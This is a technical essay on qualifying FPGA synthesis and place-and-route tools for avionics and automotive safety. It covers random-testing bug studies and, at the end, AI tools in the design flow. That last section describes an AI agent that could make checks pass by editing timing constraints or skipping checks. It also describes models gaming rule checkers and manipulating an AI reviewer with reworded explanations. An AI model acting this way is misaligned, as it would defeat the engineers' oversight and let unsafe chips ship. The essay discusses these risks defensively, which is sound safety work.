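The team can also qualify the checker. OneSpin, for example, offers an optional DO-254 qualification kit for its FPGA equivalence checker. When a project bases its tool evidence on DO-330, Fischler and colleagues recommend that a level C team qualify each design tool, the tool that checks its output, or both. They consider this choice particularly important for place-and-route tools, which change so often that they are unlikely to be qualified.

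They caution that a team relying on a qualified checker instead of a qualified design tool needs a reliable way to confirm that its checks are complete. Designers work through the list of requirements to build the chip, so they are unlikely to leave one out, but testers can easily skip one. The team may therefore have to qualify the tool that measures completeness as well.

The test cases for qualifying the checker also need known answers. For circuits as small as the brake limiter, an engineer can confirm each one by hand.

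## Past use and the evidence on tool errors

A team that can neither check a tool's output completely nor test the tool thoroughly may still be able to cite the tool's past use. The synthesis tool for the brake limiter, for example, might have produced netlists for hundreds of earlier chips without a known error. ISO 26262 and DO-254 both give some credit for such a record. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, and experiments with random designs have found errors in widely used tools.

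### What counts as relevant use

Iskande explains that ISO 26262's method of increased confidence from use depends on how closely the earlier uses resemble the new one. For the brake limiter, a good record would list chips that the tool synthesised with the same language, optimisation settings and FPGA family. Some of those chips should also contain duplicate logic. The number of licences sold would be almost useless because it doesn't show how customers used the tool.

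Objective CD-11 requires data on a tool's history that justify expecting correct results in the proposed use. The FAA warns that applicants could misread the original text of DO-254 to mean that any previous use ends the assessment, and the objective corrects this. A list of projects, versions, settings and known problems might meet the objective, but a statement such as "We have used this simulator since 2015" would not.

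The FAA's rule that a design tool's history of use is not enough on its own contradicts a note in DO-254. Applicants may still use that history to fill particular gaps in their evidence. For example, if a team's netlist simulations test a few circuits only lightly, the team could add the tool's record on similar circuits as supporting evidence.

ISO 26262 is more permissive because it lets an automotive team rely on past use alone, even for a synthesis tool, if the team can justify the choice.

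### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tool fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that *n* uses in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* uses without a failure, the team can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. The highest failure rate it cannot rule out is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The same calculation gave a limit of 1% for the 300 planted faults in the equivalence checker's validation.

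| Uses without a failure | Highest failure rate the record leaves open |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A company that has built 20 chips with a tool therefore cannot rule out that the tool gets one design in ten wrong. The evidence is usually weaker than the table indicates, because the formula assumes that the uses are independent and representative and that someone would have noticed a failure.

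Uses of a tool are seldom independent. A log of 300 synthesis runs may cover only ten chips, each synthesised 30 times with small changes. A tool that translates one design correctly will probably also translate a nearly identical one correctly, so the second run adds little evidence. The log therefore provides little more evidence than ten independent uses, which do not rule out a failure rate of 26%.

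The past uses may also not represent the new project. The brake limiter chip contains duplicate logic. If only six of 300 earlier chips did too, the record is consistent with a failure rate as high as 39% for chips of that kind.

Unnoticed failures weaken the record further. If engineers notice only one failure in ten, 300 uses without a known failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 10%, rather than 1%. A slow path might make a chip misbehave once a year, and the user might just restart the equipment. Even when engineers find a fault, they may not trace it to the tool. Fischler and colleagues report that after place and route it is often hard to tell whether the tool or incomplete timing constraints caused a timing failure. Companies have little interest in publishing such problems, and vendors' defect reports rarely include them because nobody can prove that the tool was at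 fault.

### The FAA's study of two chips

Fischler and colleagues investigated whether the usual checks would catch the errors that an unqualified design tool could insert. They followed the development of two airborne FPGAs at a large company step by step. They also interviewed engineers in the company's other divisions, staff at tool vendors, and eight designers at scientific institutions, where a faulty chip could ruin an expensive experiment or affect radiation safety or medical treatment.

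One of the two chips was the controller for the Scorpion helmet display. The other, the Interface Display Processor, connects a head-worn display to an aircraft's data and video links, and its developers intend it for both military and airline use. Largely the same people designed both chips with the same two tool suites, but they sometimes used different tools for the same step. On the processor, they avoided loose lines by writing the connections between modules as text instead of drawing them, although designers who work this way sometimes list signals in the wrong order.

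Both chips had many errors during development. The study found no error caused by a design tool malfunctioning during proper use, even among the errors that earlier checks had missed. A developer's mistake caused or contributed to every error. When the teams tested the physical chips, the most common errors in both the processor and the helmet display came from wrong timing constraints and circuit boards that did not match their specified timing.

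The interviews revealed one recent case in which a synthesis tool produced a netlist with the wrong function, because somebody had run the tool on a 32-bit operating system when it was built for a 64-bit one. Otherwise the designers trusted synthesis, but all of them distrusted the results of place and route. Suspicious incidents were more common with new versions of a chip, particularly new generations. The designers also distrusted ready-made design blocks. One vendor's memory controller had a flaw that took six months to fix, and the designer who reported it eventually wrote a replacement.

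This is weak evidence about how often tools fail. Two clean projects rule out only failure rates above 78%. The interviews cover many more designs, but Fischler and colleagues do not count them, and people forget old problems or never learn their cause. The study rates the risk of incorrect synthesis as "very low", which means that none of the designers had met or heard of such an error, so the rating summarises what they remembered. The study is better evidence about which mistakes developers make, because the project teams found and diagnosed those mistakes one by one.

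### Testing tools with random designs

Researchers can look for tool errors directly by giving a tool thousands of random inputs and checking each result. In 2011, Yang, Chen and colleagues did this for compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. A tester compiles each program with several compilers and compares what the compiled versions do. Herklotz, Du and colleagues later adapted Csmith to test four tools that turn C programs into hardware designs, in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of High-Level Synthesis Tools*.

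Herklotz and Wickerson (2020) tested synthesis tools in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*. Their program, Verismith, generates a random, valid Verilog design and passes it to a synthesis tool. An equivalence checker then compares the netlist with the original design. The designs avoid constructs that Verilog leaves undefined, so a difference points to an error in the tool. Verismith then removes about half of the design at a time, keeping whichever half still triggers the error, until only a few lines are left.

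Over 18,000 processor-hours, they found wrong netlists from every tool except Quartus Prime:

| Tool | Random designs | Wrong netlists | Distinct cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivado 2018.2 | 47,992 | 1,134 (2.4%) | at least 5 |
| XST 14.7 | 47,992 | 539 (1.1%) | at least 2 |
| Quartus Prime 19.2 | 80,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Quartus Prime Lite 19.1 | 43 | 17 (40%) | 1 |
| Yosys 0.8 | 26,400 | 7,164 (27%) | at least 1 |
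| Yosys, development version | 51,000 | 7,224 (14%) | at least 4 |
| Yosys 0.9 | 26,400 | 611 (2.3%) | at least 1 |

Yosys is open source, and the others are commercial. The last column counts cases that still looked different from one another after Verismith shortened them, although two such cases can come from the same bug. In each of these failures, the tool finished and produced a netlist with the wrong behaviour. Vivado also crashed on 566 designs, but a crash is much less dangerous because it leaves no netlist to use.

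Herklotz and Wickerson reported 11 bugs, and the developers confirmed them all. Seven produced wrong netlists (four in Yosys and three in Vivado), three caused crashes, and one was in the simulator the researchers used to confirm their results. An earlier random testing tool, VlogHammer, had found around 75 bugs in commercial synthesis tools and simulators.

The two Quartus results show that a clean record can mislead. By the 3/*n* rule, 80,300 designs without a failure put the failure rate of Quartus Prime below 0.004%. But the rule applies only to designs like those tested, and the researchers had to switch off some of the tool's optimisations to run the test. The Lite edition got 17 of 43 designs wrong, and all 17 failures involved one function, which converts a value to a signed number. When the researchers left that function out, the tool translated another 137 designs correctly. A company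 that never used the function could therefore have built up a clean record with the Lite edition.

Place and route was harder to test, because each run is slow and a netlist has many correct layouts. Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson (2026), in *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines*, gave 57,316 random netlists to Vivado 2024.2 and checked whether the logic was still the same afterwards. It had changed in 1,904 cases, or 3.3%. The researchers traced failures to two bugs, both in steps where the tool simplifies the circuit:

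- Vivado replaced an input that should have been 1 with a constant 0. The input belonged to a component whose function can change while the chip is running.
- Vivado connected an output directly to one of the circuit's inputs, bypassing the carry logic that should have produced its value.

AMD, which now owns Vivado, confirmed and fixed the first bug. When the paper appeared, AMD had acknowledged the report of the second but had not confirmed the bug. The method cannot detect wrong wiring or timing faults, so the experiment could not measure how common those are.

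Later work has extended random testing to more tools. *SynFuzz* (2025) uses the commercial synthesis tools Synopsys Design Compiler and Cadence Genus. *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025) points out that Verismith generates only Verilog, so its results don't show how well the same tools handle VHDL. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025) reports tests on three older and three recent releases of Yosys, Vivado and Quartus Prime, and notes that these may not represent other tools.

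### Would an ordinary design trigger these errors?

In one of the Vivado bugs, the design was supposed to copy only the lowest bit of a two-bit input. For an input of 2 (binary 10), the output should have been 0, but the circuit Vivado produced copied both bits and output 2. The error appeared in a design that tested the same condition twice, with one test nested inside the other. An engineer would rarely write that on purpose, but a program that generates hardware descriptions might, and so might two people editing the same code.

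One of the Yosys bugs needed only a multiplication and a shift. The design multiplied a three-bit number by 6 and shifted a 1 to the right by the result. For an input of 4, the product is 24 (binary 11000). Yosys should have used only the last three bits, giving a shift of zero and an output of 1. It kept the extra bits, shifted the 1 out of range and produced 0. The code is still odd, though less so than the Vivado example.

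Herklotz and Wickerson say it is hard to know how often production code would trigger their bugs. They quote a Xilinx user who called one of the Vivado bugs "rather critical", but this is one person's view of one bug. The percentages in the table do not measure this frequency either, because a single bug can cause thousands of failures if the random generator often produces the construct that triggers it.

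The place-and-route experiment is further from normal use. Cosgrove and colleagues included netlists that synthesis tools would not produce, because vendors will already have tested the ordinary ones well. They defend this choice by arguing that engineers sometimes edit netlists by hand, that future synthesis tools may produce different netlists, and that the same bugs could also affect ordinary ones. These are good reasons to fix the bugs, but they do not show that a typical project would encounter one, and the 3.3% figure almost certainly overstates that project's risk.

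### How the two kinds of evidence fit together

The experiments show that mature tools contain errors, and the interviews suggest that designers rarely notice one in their own work. These findings are compatible. Even if Vivado's 2.4% error rate applied to ordinary designs, there would be a 95% chance that two chips would both be free of such errors, so the two detailed case studies were unlikely to reveal a problem of that size. The interviews are more informative because they cover dozens of projects. At a rate of 2.4%, the designers would probably have remembered several wrong netlists, so the rate for ordinary designs is probably lower.

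Some of the errors may also have gone unrecorded. Fischler's designers had dealt with older synthesis errors by reorganising the hardware description. An engineer who rewrites a few lines until the simulation passes may never find out that the original lines were correct.

The two bodies of evidence conflict on one point, which is how aggressively the tools optimise. Fischler and colleagues attribute the good record of synthesis partly to its modest optimisation. Herklotz and Wickerson say aggressive optimisation makes these tools prone to bugs, and the Yosys error with the shift came from an optimisation step. The FAA's study similarly describes the translation of logic during place and route as simple and direct, but both bugs found in 2026 arose because Vivado was changing the logic. The experiments are the better evidence because they identify particular optimisations that went wrong.

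The designers' good experience may also be specific to their tools, so a team that uses another tool can't assume it would have had the same experience. They synthesised one of the two chips with Quartus II, an earlier product in the same line as Quartus Prime, and Quartus Prime produced no wrong netlists in the random tests.

The most likely explanation is that popular synthesis tools nearly always translate ordinary code correctly but make mistakes with unusual combinations of features. Nobody can tell in advance whether a new design contains such a combination. A long record is therefore a good reason to choose a tool, but engineers should still check the final netlist.

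### New versions and frozen versions

A new version of a tool differs from the version whose past use was recorded. Some of the old evidence still applies to parts of the program that have not changed, but users of a commercial tool usually cannot tell which parts those are.

Herklotz and Wickerson measured the effect by running the same designs through four releases of Vivado. They excluded the designs that took too long, which left 703. Versions 2016.1 and 2016.2 failed on the same 22 designs, version 2017.4 on 28, and version 2018.2 on 43. Of those 43, 28 had worked in both 2016 versions. A company with a clean record on such designs in 2016 could have started getting wrong netlists two years later without changing its code.

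The failure rate of Yosys, by contrast, fell from 27% in version 0.8 to 2.3% in version 0.9, after its developers fixed bugs that the researchers had reported. A new release can therefore be better or worse than the old one, and users cannot tell which from the old one's record.

Many teams freeze the version at the start of a project for this reason. This preserves whatever evidence they have, but also the bugs. AMD fixed the confirmed place-and-route bug in Vivado 2025.2, so a team that has frozen version 2024.2 still has it. If the team knows about the bug, it can use AMD's suggested workaround without upgrading, by marking the affected cells or signals so that the tool does not optimise them. Before any upgrade, the team could run its earlier designs through both versions and use an equivalence checker to compare each new netlist with its hardware description.

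Freezing the version also helps with repairs years later. Fischler and colleagues recommend that teams at levels A to C build the chip's configuration twice before verification and confirm that the results are identical. If engineers can reproduce a configuration exactly, they can correct a small defect in a mature chip and still use its years of correct service as evidence for the rest of the design, although they have to repeat the full verification.

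### What vendors disclose

A team can avoid a known bug only if the vendor tells its customers about it. Fischler and colleagues found no unfixed bugs in vendors' public defect lists, which they took as a strong sign that those vendors disclose a bug only once they have a fix to announce. If so, a team could check the list, find nothing, and finish its chip with a tool whose vendor already knew about a serious bug. They concluded that such a record would not meet DO-254's guidelines on service experience.

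It recommends that the FAA set clear requirements for how vendors document their tools' history and defects, and that vendors actively collect and publish known errors. A useful record would also show which developments had used the tool. The FAA now asks for something similar when applicants buy ready-made design blocks for a chip. It says that known errors should be available to the user, the supplier should have a way to send updates, and the service data should cover the applicant's own use of the block. CD-11 does not list such conditions for tools, although a tool history that omits open bugs is hard to consider credible.

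More disclosure would make some tools look worse. Yosys has public bug reports, and its developers fixed most of the reported bugs within a day. A buyer who only counted entries might still prefer a commercial tool with a short list of old, solved problems, despite knowing much less about what was still wrong with it.

Fischler and colleagues also propose a register of chip versions and place-and-route releases that have been used successfully often enough to count as reliable. They hope users with less at stake would run into the early errors before aircraft makers did. A register could pool the experience of many companies, which would help because any one company has few projects. But FPGA vendors introduce a new chip generation every three or four years and may update their software several times in between. Few combinations of chip and software release would collect 300 independent projects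 before they were out of date.

The register would also need to record how each project checked its results. A project that compared the logic before and after place and route, and measured signal timings on the chip, provides much stronger evidence of success than one that only shipped a product, because a failure in the latter may have gone unnoticed.

### Does qualification target the errors that occur?

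Fischler and colleagues think mature synthesis tools could reasonably be candidates for qualification, because they do not have to change with every new chip. So could simulators that check only a netlist's logic, and tools that feed tests to the finished chip. They consider qualification infeasible for detailed timing simulators because these, like place-and-route tools, must be updated for new chips. Qualification is therefore most practical for tools that designers already trust and least practical for place and route, which they all distrust.

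Qualification would also have prevented few of the errors in the study. A qualified place-and-route tool will still apply a wrong clock speed if the designer enters one. The designers said that synthesis tools "do what you tell them to do". Qualification might have prevented the one wrong netlist, because the evidence would have specified the operating system. It could also cover more of the common mistakes if the rules required an examination of how a tool's interface misleads its users, as the study recommends.

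Fischler and colleagues recommend treating the timing constraints file as source code, with reviews and controlled versions, and separately reviewing how the chip handles clocks and resets. DO-254 mentions timing constraints only once. Reviewing a file takes far less work than qualifying a tool, and it addresses the most common cause of the faults that both teams found on the physical chips.

Supporters of qualification can fairly reply that accidents are caused by the rare errors that survive every test, not by the ones people find during development. A wrong netlist could be such an error, and the study rates incorrect synthesis as very unlikely but very severe. But a missing timing constraint can cause that kind of error too.

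The reply also assumes that qualification would find such errors. Cosgrove and colleagues note that Vivado has been certified to ISO 26262, but their tests found two bugs in it. A qualification suite mostly tests the features users are expected to need, one at a time or in common combinations, while the bugs found by random testing tend to involve unusual features. Vendors could add random designs to their suites, but this is slow. *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (2025) criticises Verismith for taking two years and about 16,000 processor-hours to find 11 bugs, or nearly 1,500 processor-hours per bug.

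Proving a tool correct would give stronger assurance than testing it. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved mathematically that much of it works correctly. Herklotz and Wickerson report that tests with Csmith still found bugs in the unproven parts. They add that building a fully proven synthesis tool with competitive performance would take enormous effort.

Checking the output is more promising. Equivalence checking would have caught the wrong netlists in the synthesis experiment, because Verismith found them that way. In the place-and-route experiment, a program that searches mathematically for an input on which two circuits differ found every error, and simulation with 100,000 random inputs revealed none that it had missed. The search proved only 3,475 of 55,757 layouts correct within its time limit, but a team with a single chip to check can let it run much longer.

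The brake limiter team would therefore do better to run an equivalence checker on the final netlist and have a colleague review the timing constraints than to spend the same effort qualifying the synthesis tool.

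## Can a design tool that uses AI be qualified?

Equivalence checking on the final netlist gives much the same protection against wrong logic whether or not the synthesis tool uses AI, because the check does not depend on how the tool produced the netlist. AI is harder to deal with when it writes the description that the checker uses as its reference, or when it decides whether the checks have passed.

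### AI that chooses a tool's settings

Synthesis and place-and-route tools have many settings, such as how aggressively to optimise. A machine learning model can try many combinations and learn from the results which ones produce a small, fast chip, instead of following rules that somebody wrote. The ordinary tools still produce the netlist and the layout, and the team still runs its usual checks.

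For the brake limiter, such a model is TI2 because its choices affect the netlist. But equivalence checking, timing analysis and the search for both copies of the comparison work on any netlist, so TD1 and TCL1 are reasonable. On DO-254's chart, the same checks let the team answer yes at item 3 and stop there.

The team should still restrict which settings the model can change. Merging the two copies makes the circuit smaller, so a model that looks for small circuits may learn to switch off the instruction to keep both. The search would reveal this, but locking the setting as well is safer.

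Trying many settings also makes an undetected error more likely. In the earlier example of a tool with an imperfect check, 5 of every 100,000 runs produced an undetected error. If a model tries 1,000 combinations and the check runs on each, the chance that at least one faulty netlist passes is about 5%. A missing connection often makes a circuit smaller, so the model might select the faulty netlist as the best one. This matters little if equivalence checking covers the whole circuit, but it is a concern if the team only simulates selected cases.

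AI can also affect the checks. Siemens' *Solido and AI-powered EDA* (2026) promotes AI-powered tools for designing and simulating custom chips. The chip manufacturer TSMC has included Solido in the reference flow (the recommended tools and steps) for its A14 manufacturing process. If a simulation tool used a model to predict which cases mattered and skipped the rest, a wrong prediction could make it miss a fault. Unless the team had another way to find faults in the skipped cases, the tool would be at TCL3.

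TSMC's certification is about designing for its manufacturing process and is not a safety certificate. A buyer should ask Siemens whether Solido's separate ISO 26262 certificate covers the AI functions.

### AI that writes descriptions, tests or requirements

A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can write code. If a language model writes the brake limiter's hardware description and sets the threshold at 125 bar instead of 120, equivalence checking will miss the mistake, just as it would if a designer had made it. The team has to find it through review or tests based on the requirement. If the chip is too large to test completely, this suggests TD2 and therefore TCL2.

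In software, *Generating Automotive Code* (2025) describes a process in which a language model writes C++ code for adaptive cruise control. Engineers focus on specifications and tests, which guide the model through repeated attempts. The process also includes static analysis and formal verification. The resulting system ran in CARLA, a driving simulator.

An AI model can write a test that misses a fault. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives the example of a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets its expected value by calling the same function again, rather than working out the temperature from the requirement, so it can never fail. A coverage tool would still count the function as tested.

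DO-254 would treat a model that only writes tests as a verification tool, and item 4 exempts verification tools at level C. The rules for tools would therefore not require anyone on a level C project to look for tests like this one.

Mistakes in requirements are the hardest to catch with later checks. If a model writes the wrong brake pressure limit into a requirement, the designer and the testers will both work to that limit. Only someone who knows the braking system is likely to notice the error.

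Safety analyses have a similar problem. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes using language models to draft the analysis that lists how each part of a chip could fail and how the chip would detect the failure. The paper considers the risk of invented content unacceptable for certification if the model works alone, so it proposes connecting the model to a database that links each requirement to its implementation, tests, evidence and the relevant clause of ISO 26262. Such a database could expose a missing link but probably wouldn't reveal a failure that nobody had thought of.

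Using one model to write both the description and the tests makes the tests much less useful. The model might misread the requirement and assume that the circuit should output zero when a request exceeds 120 bar. The description would then pass the tests even though both were wrong. Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same mistakes even though they worked separately, and two outputs from the same model are likely to share even more.

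A team could argue that none of this requires special rules. Engineers also misread requirements and write useless tests, and ISO 26262 does not assign them a confidence level, because the process exists to catch their mistakes. This argument is reasonable if people check the model's work as carefully as they would check a colleague's, but weaker if the model writes far more than the reviewers can read.

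### AI that runs the flow

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that can operate other programs and decide what to do next. An agent could run synthesis, place-and-route and all the checks, read the reports, fix problems and declare the chip ready.

Such an agent can both introduce a fault and hide one. Suppose a signal in the brake limiter takes 11 nanoseconds to settle, but the clock allows only 10. The agent could reroute the signal, or change the clock speed in the timing constraints file from 100 to 80 megahertz, which allows 12.5 nanoseconds. Either change makes the timing analysis pass. After the second, the chip will still run at 100 megahertz on the circuit board, so the signal will arrive too late.

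If the agent can edit the constraints, skip a check or dismiss a warning, the checks provide little protection against its mistakes. The rating would be TD3, and the agent would be at TCL3. The team can improve this by using a script that the agent cannot change to decide whether the release goes ahead. The script would run the equivalence checker, the timing analysis with approved constraints and the search for both copies, and would block the release if any of them failed.

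The ratings for the brake limiter would then be roughly as follows:

| What the AI does | Checks that the AI cannot influence | TD | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses synthesis settings | Equivalence checking, timing analysis and a search for both copies | TD1 | TCL1 |
| Writes the hardware description | Review, and selected tests that a person wrote from the requirement | TD2 | TCL2 |
| Writes the hardware description and the tests | A quick review | TD3 | TCL3 |
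| Runs the flow and decides whether the chip passes | None | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Runs the flow, but a locked script decides | Equivalence checking, timing analysis and a search for both copies | TD1 | TCL1 |

Developers are already combining agents with formal checks for software. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) surveys the history of a program that searches code for violations of stated properties. It reports a first industrial deployment of agents with this kind of checking built in, through the NVIDIA-OpenSMA framework. Cordeiro is the program's lead developer, which the survey discloses.

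In one use they cover, an unreliable model helps with a reliable check. To prove that a loop in a program is correct, a checker often needs an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. Invariants are hard to find, so a language model can suggest them. If the checker confirms each suggestion before relying on it, a wrong one wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. But if the agent also chooses which property to prove, it could prove one that is true and irrelevant to safety.

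### The argument that nobody can qualify these tools

If an AI tool is rated TCL2 or TCL3, or reaches item 7 on DO-254's chart, the team has to qualify it or add checks. In September 2025, Seres called qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible" for language models. Charrier (2026), who works for the software company Wind River, was also doubtful, and argued in *AI-Based Tooling* that a person must stay involved until the qualification standard changes.

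The argument is that qualification needs a precise statement of what the tool should do, repeatable results, tests that represent its real use, and a fixed version. A language model seems to lack all four. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on AI and functional safety, lists similar difficulties in verifying AI, including missing specifications, limited test coverage, unpredictability and drift. Its text is identical to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

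A tool that uses AI to write a hardware description from a requirement is much harder to test than a synthesis tool. A synthesis tool's main requirement is precise: the netlist must behave exactly like the hardware description. The AI tool has no such precise statement of correct behaviour, because the requirement it starts from is in ordinary language and may be ambiguous or incomplete.

A team can get around this by giving the model a narrower task. Seres recommends using a separate model for each specific use and verifying it for that use. A model that only turned tables of inputs and outputs into VHDL would have a precise requirement, since each circuit must match its table. But checking the output often works best for the tasks that are easiest to specify. In this case, an equivalence checker could check every circuit the model wrote, so the team would have little reason to qualify the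 model.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different code each time. Charrier considers this a poor fit for qualification, where tools are expected to be deterministic and predictable.

Two hardware descriptions can differ and both be correct, so variation in a model's output is not necessarily an error. Place-and-route tools also make pseudo-random changes. Once the team has stored and checked a description, it no longer matters what the model would write next time.

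Varying output makes the model harder to test. If a request produces correct code in 99 of 100 runs, one successful test shows very little. By the 3/*n* rule, the team would need about 300 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate above 1% on that one request. The team could instead switch off the model's random choices and keep the software and hardware that run it unchanged. This makes the test repeatable, but a slightly different request might still produce a wrong answer. Before relying on this solution, or deciding that varying output disqualifies a tool, a team should read DO-330's text on determinism.

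Nobody can test every request that an engineer might make of an AI tool, or every design that an engineer might give to a conventional synthesis tool. If qualification required a finite set of tests that represents real use, conventional tools couldn't be qualified either.

A successful test tells us more about how a synthesis tool will handle the next case than it does for a language model. A synthesis tool applies the same rules wherever a construct appears, although unusual combinations of constructs can expose bugs. A language model may handle a requirement correctly and then fail when someone rewords it.

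Statistical validation is a partial answer. By the same rule, 3,000 representative tasks without an error would rule out an error rate above 0.1% on such tasks. But if the project uses the model for 500 tasks, an error rate of 0.1% would still mean a 39% chance of at least one error. The test would help the team choose a model, but it would not justify leaving the output unchecked. The team would also need a reliable way to judge all 3,000 answers.

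A vendor may update or withdraw a model that customers use over the internet. Engineers can avoid this by running a fixed copy themselves or getting a contractual guarantee that the version will not change. They also have to freeze the instructions, reference documents and other software that affect the output.

TR 5469 takes a similar approach. Its example classification allows AI to keep learning while in use only if the AI has no effect on a safety function. This objection is the easiest of the four to answer.

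The first and third objections remain serious for open-ended tasks such as writing a hardware description from a page of text. A language model could pass a large test suite for such a task and still be too unreliable to use without checks.

ISO 26262 may leave a way around this. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL A or B, it highly recommends relying on past use or evaluating the vendor's development process. A team could cite a popular model's millions of users and its well-run vendor. An assessor should be sceptical, because few of those users write hardware descriptions, many would not notice a mistake, and vendors often replace their models.

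Validas' *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications* is more optimistic, arguing that engineers can use ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 to establish confidence in AI tools and agents as well as conventional ones. Validas sells qualification services, but it is right that the classification works for any tool, because TI and TD do not depend on how the tool works inside. Validas also points out that TCL1 can cost more than qualification if people have to check everything by hand. If the classification shows that a general-purpose tool needs qualification, validating it is the hard part.

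### Using an unqualified tool and reviewing its output

Most teams will probably leave the AI tool unqualified and check its output. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) argues that safety-critical industries already accept tools whose internal workings nobody has certified, as long as qualified people verify the output within an approved process. It proposes making a named person responsible for every statement that enters the project's records.

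*Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) found that invented content made it almost impossible to use a model's output without verifying it. An expert usually reviews the results, and many teams have the model produce a formal design that they can check before it writes any code. Petrovic and colleagues used a language model to help summarise the papers they surveyed, so their own work also depends on expert review.

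For the brake limiter, a careful version of this process could work as follows:

1. The engineer records the model's version, the request and the documents supplied with it, and marks the resulting hardware description as AI-written.
2. A colleague who did not write the request compares the description with the requirement, line by line.
3. A tester who has not seen the description writes tests from the requirement.
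4. A lint tool checks the coding rules, and a simulator runs the tests.
5. The reviewer records what they checked and what they changed. Nobody can use the description until this is complete.

Seres considers it essential to track which material AI wrote and whether anyone has reviewed it, because an unreviewed draft can otherwise look exactly like finished work. Astra Labs, where Seres works, is developing software for such tracking, so it has a commercial interest in the recommendation.

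Reviewers can miss more mistakes when they have too much material to review. As an invented example, suppose an engineer makes a serious mistake in 10 of 100 modules, and a reviewer with plenty of time catches 90% of them, leaving one. A language model might make only five mistakes in 100 modules but produce the modules so quickly that a hurried reviewer catches only 60% of the mistakes, leaving two. A team therefore should not reduce its reviews just because a new model makes fewer mistakes.

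EASA (2026) wants people who work with AI systems in aviation to have a clear and workable role, with training and the ability to override the system, rather than simply being placed "in the loop". The equivalent for a reviewer would be enough time, access to the original requirement and the authority to reject the work.

### How well people and tools catch the errors

Conventional tools can find many faults in AI-written code. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots for C++ code that calculates checksums, which systems use to detect corrupted data. The request specified full compliance with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems. A static analysis tool found between 13 and 67 violations in each program, for a total of 155 in 314 lines. One of the five programs did not compile.

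The code was probably less dangerous than these numbers suggest. Of ChatGPT's 18 violations, 12 came from a single line of test data. ChatGPT also corrected the one violation of a mandatory rule in the checksum calculation itself when Umer asked it to. Umer gave each chatbot the task only once, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones in the study. The study still shows that a model can fail to follow an explicit instruction, and that an ordinary tool can easily detect the failure.

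A larger and more recent study used production code. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) built a coding assistant for the automotive supplier AUMOVIO. The assistant can generate code, edit it or check it against rules, and developers can run the check themselves at any time. Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that a check the agent can skip is unreliable, and that the model that wrote the code is poorly placed to judge whether that code needs scrutiny.

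They tested several models on 822 functions, 574 in C and 248 in C++. Even the version with the fewest problems in C averaged 1.22 coding rule violations and 0.54 architecture rule violations per function, or about 1,000 violations across the C functions.

The generated C code nevertheless scored better than code that AUMOVIO's engineers had written and shipped. Zinovyeva and colleagues do not conclude that the generated code was better. The models received the same rules that the checkers used for scoring, and the checkers only looked for simple patterns in the text and could not, for example, follow data through a program. A model can become very good at passing such a check without improving at anything the check doesn't cover, so a team should leave some of its checks out of the instructions it gives the model.

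Nine AUMOVIO developers also used the assistant on real projects for two weeks. They reported using its checking function more than its other functions, including on code they had written themselves. This suggests that developers will use an independent check if it is convenient, but the pilot did not measure what share of errors the developers or the tool caught.

Feedback from tools can also improve the code. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite a 2024 study of code for industrial controllers, in which extra training and repeated automatic verification raised the success rate from 47% to 72%. More than a quarter of attempts still failed, although newer models would probably do better.

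A second AI system is a riskier reviewer. Zinovyeva and colleagues also cite Mitropoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that how a code change was described influenced automated reviews of it. An attacker who kept rewording the description and testing it on a copy of the reviewer succeeded every time. An agent could unintentionally have a similar effect if it keeps revising its explanation until the reviewer approves. The team should therefore limit the number of attempts and show the reviewer the code without the agent's explanation.

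These studies counted rule violations, successful programs and successful attacks, mostly in software. None of them measured the share of serious errors in AI-written hardware descriptions that a reviewer catches, which is the number most needed for a TD rating of human review. If a team plants 20 errors to measure this and a reviewer finds 18, the team can be 95% confident only that the reviewer catches more than about 72% of such errors. That result might support TD2, but TD1 would be hard to justify.

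### What the rules say about AI tools

TR 5469 classifies AI by how people use it and by how well existing methods can show that it is safe. AI that engineers use only during development is at usage level B1 if "automated decision-making of the function developed using AI technology is possible", and at B2 if it is not.

This wording is ambiguous. The brake limiter reduces the pressure without human approval, so on a literal reading any AI tool that helps develop it is B1, even a chatbot that only explains warnings. Validas instead places a tool at B1 if it influences code or tests that enter the product, and at B2 if it only assists engineers, which would include the chatbot.

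The difference has little practical effect, because the report's example table treats both levels the same. The technology class matters more. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as further verification. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. A team that uses AI to choose synthesis settings could argue for Class II, because equivalence checking provides the additional verification.

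ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 will contain guidance, and Part 3 will give examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, experts in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together.

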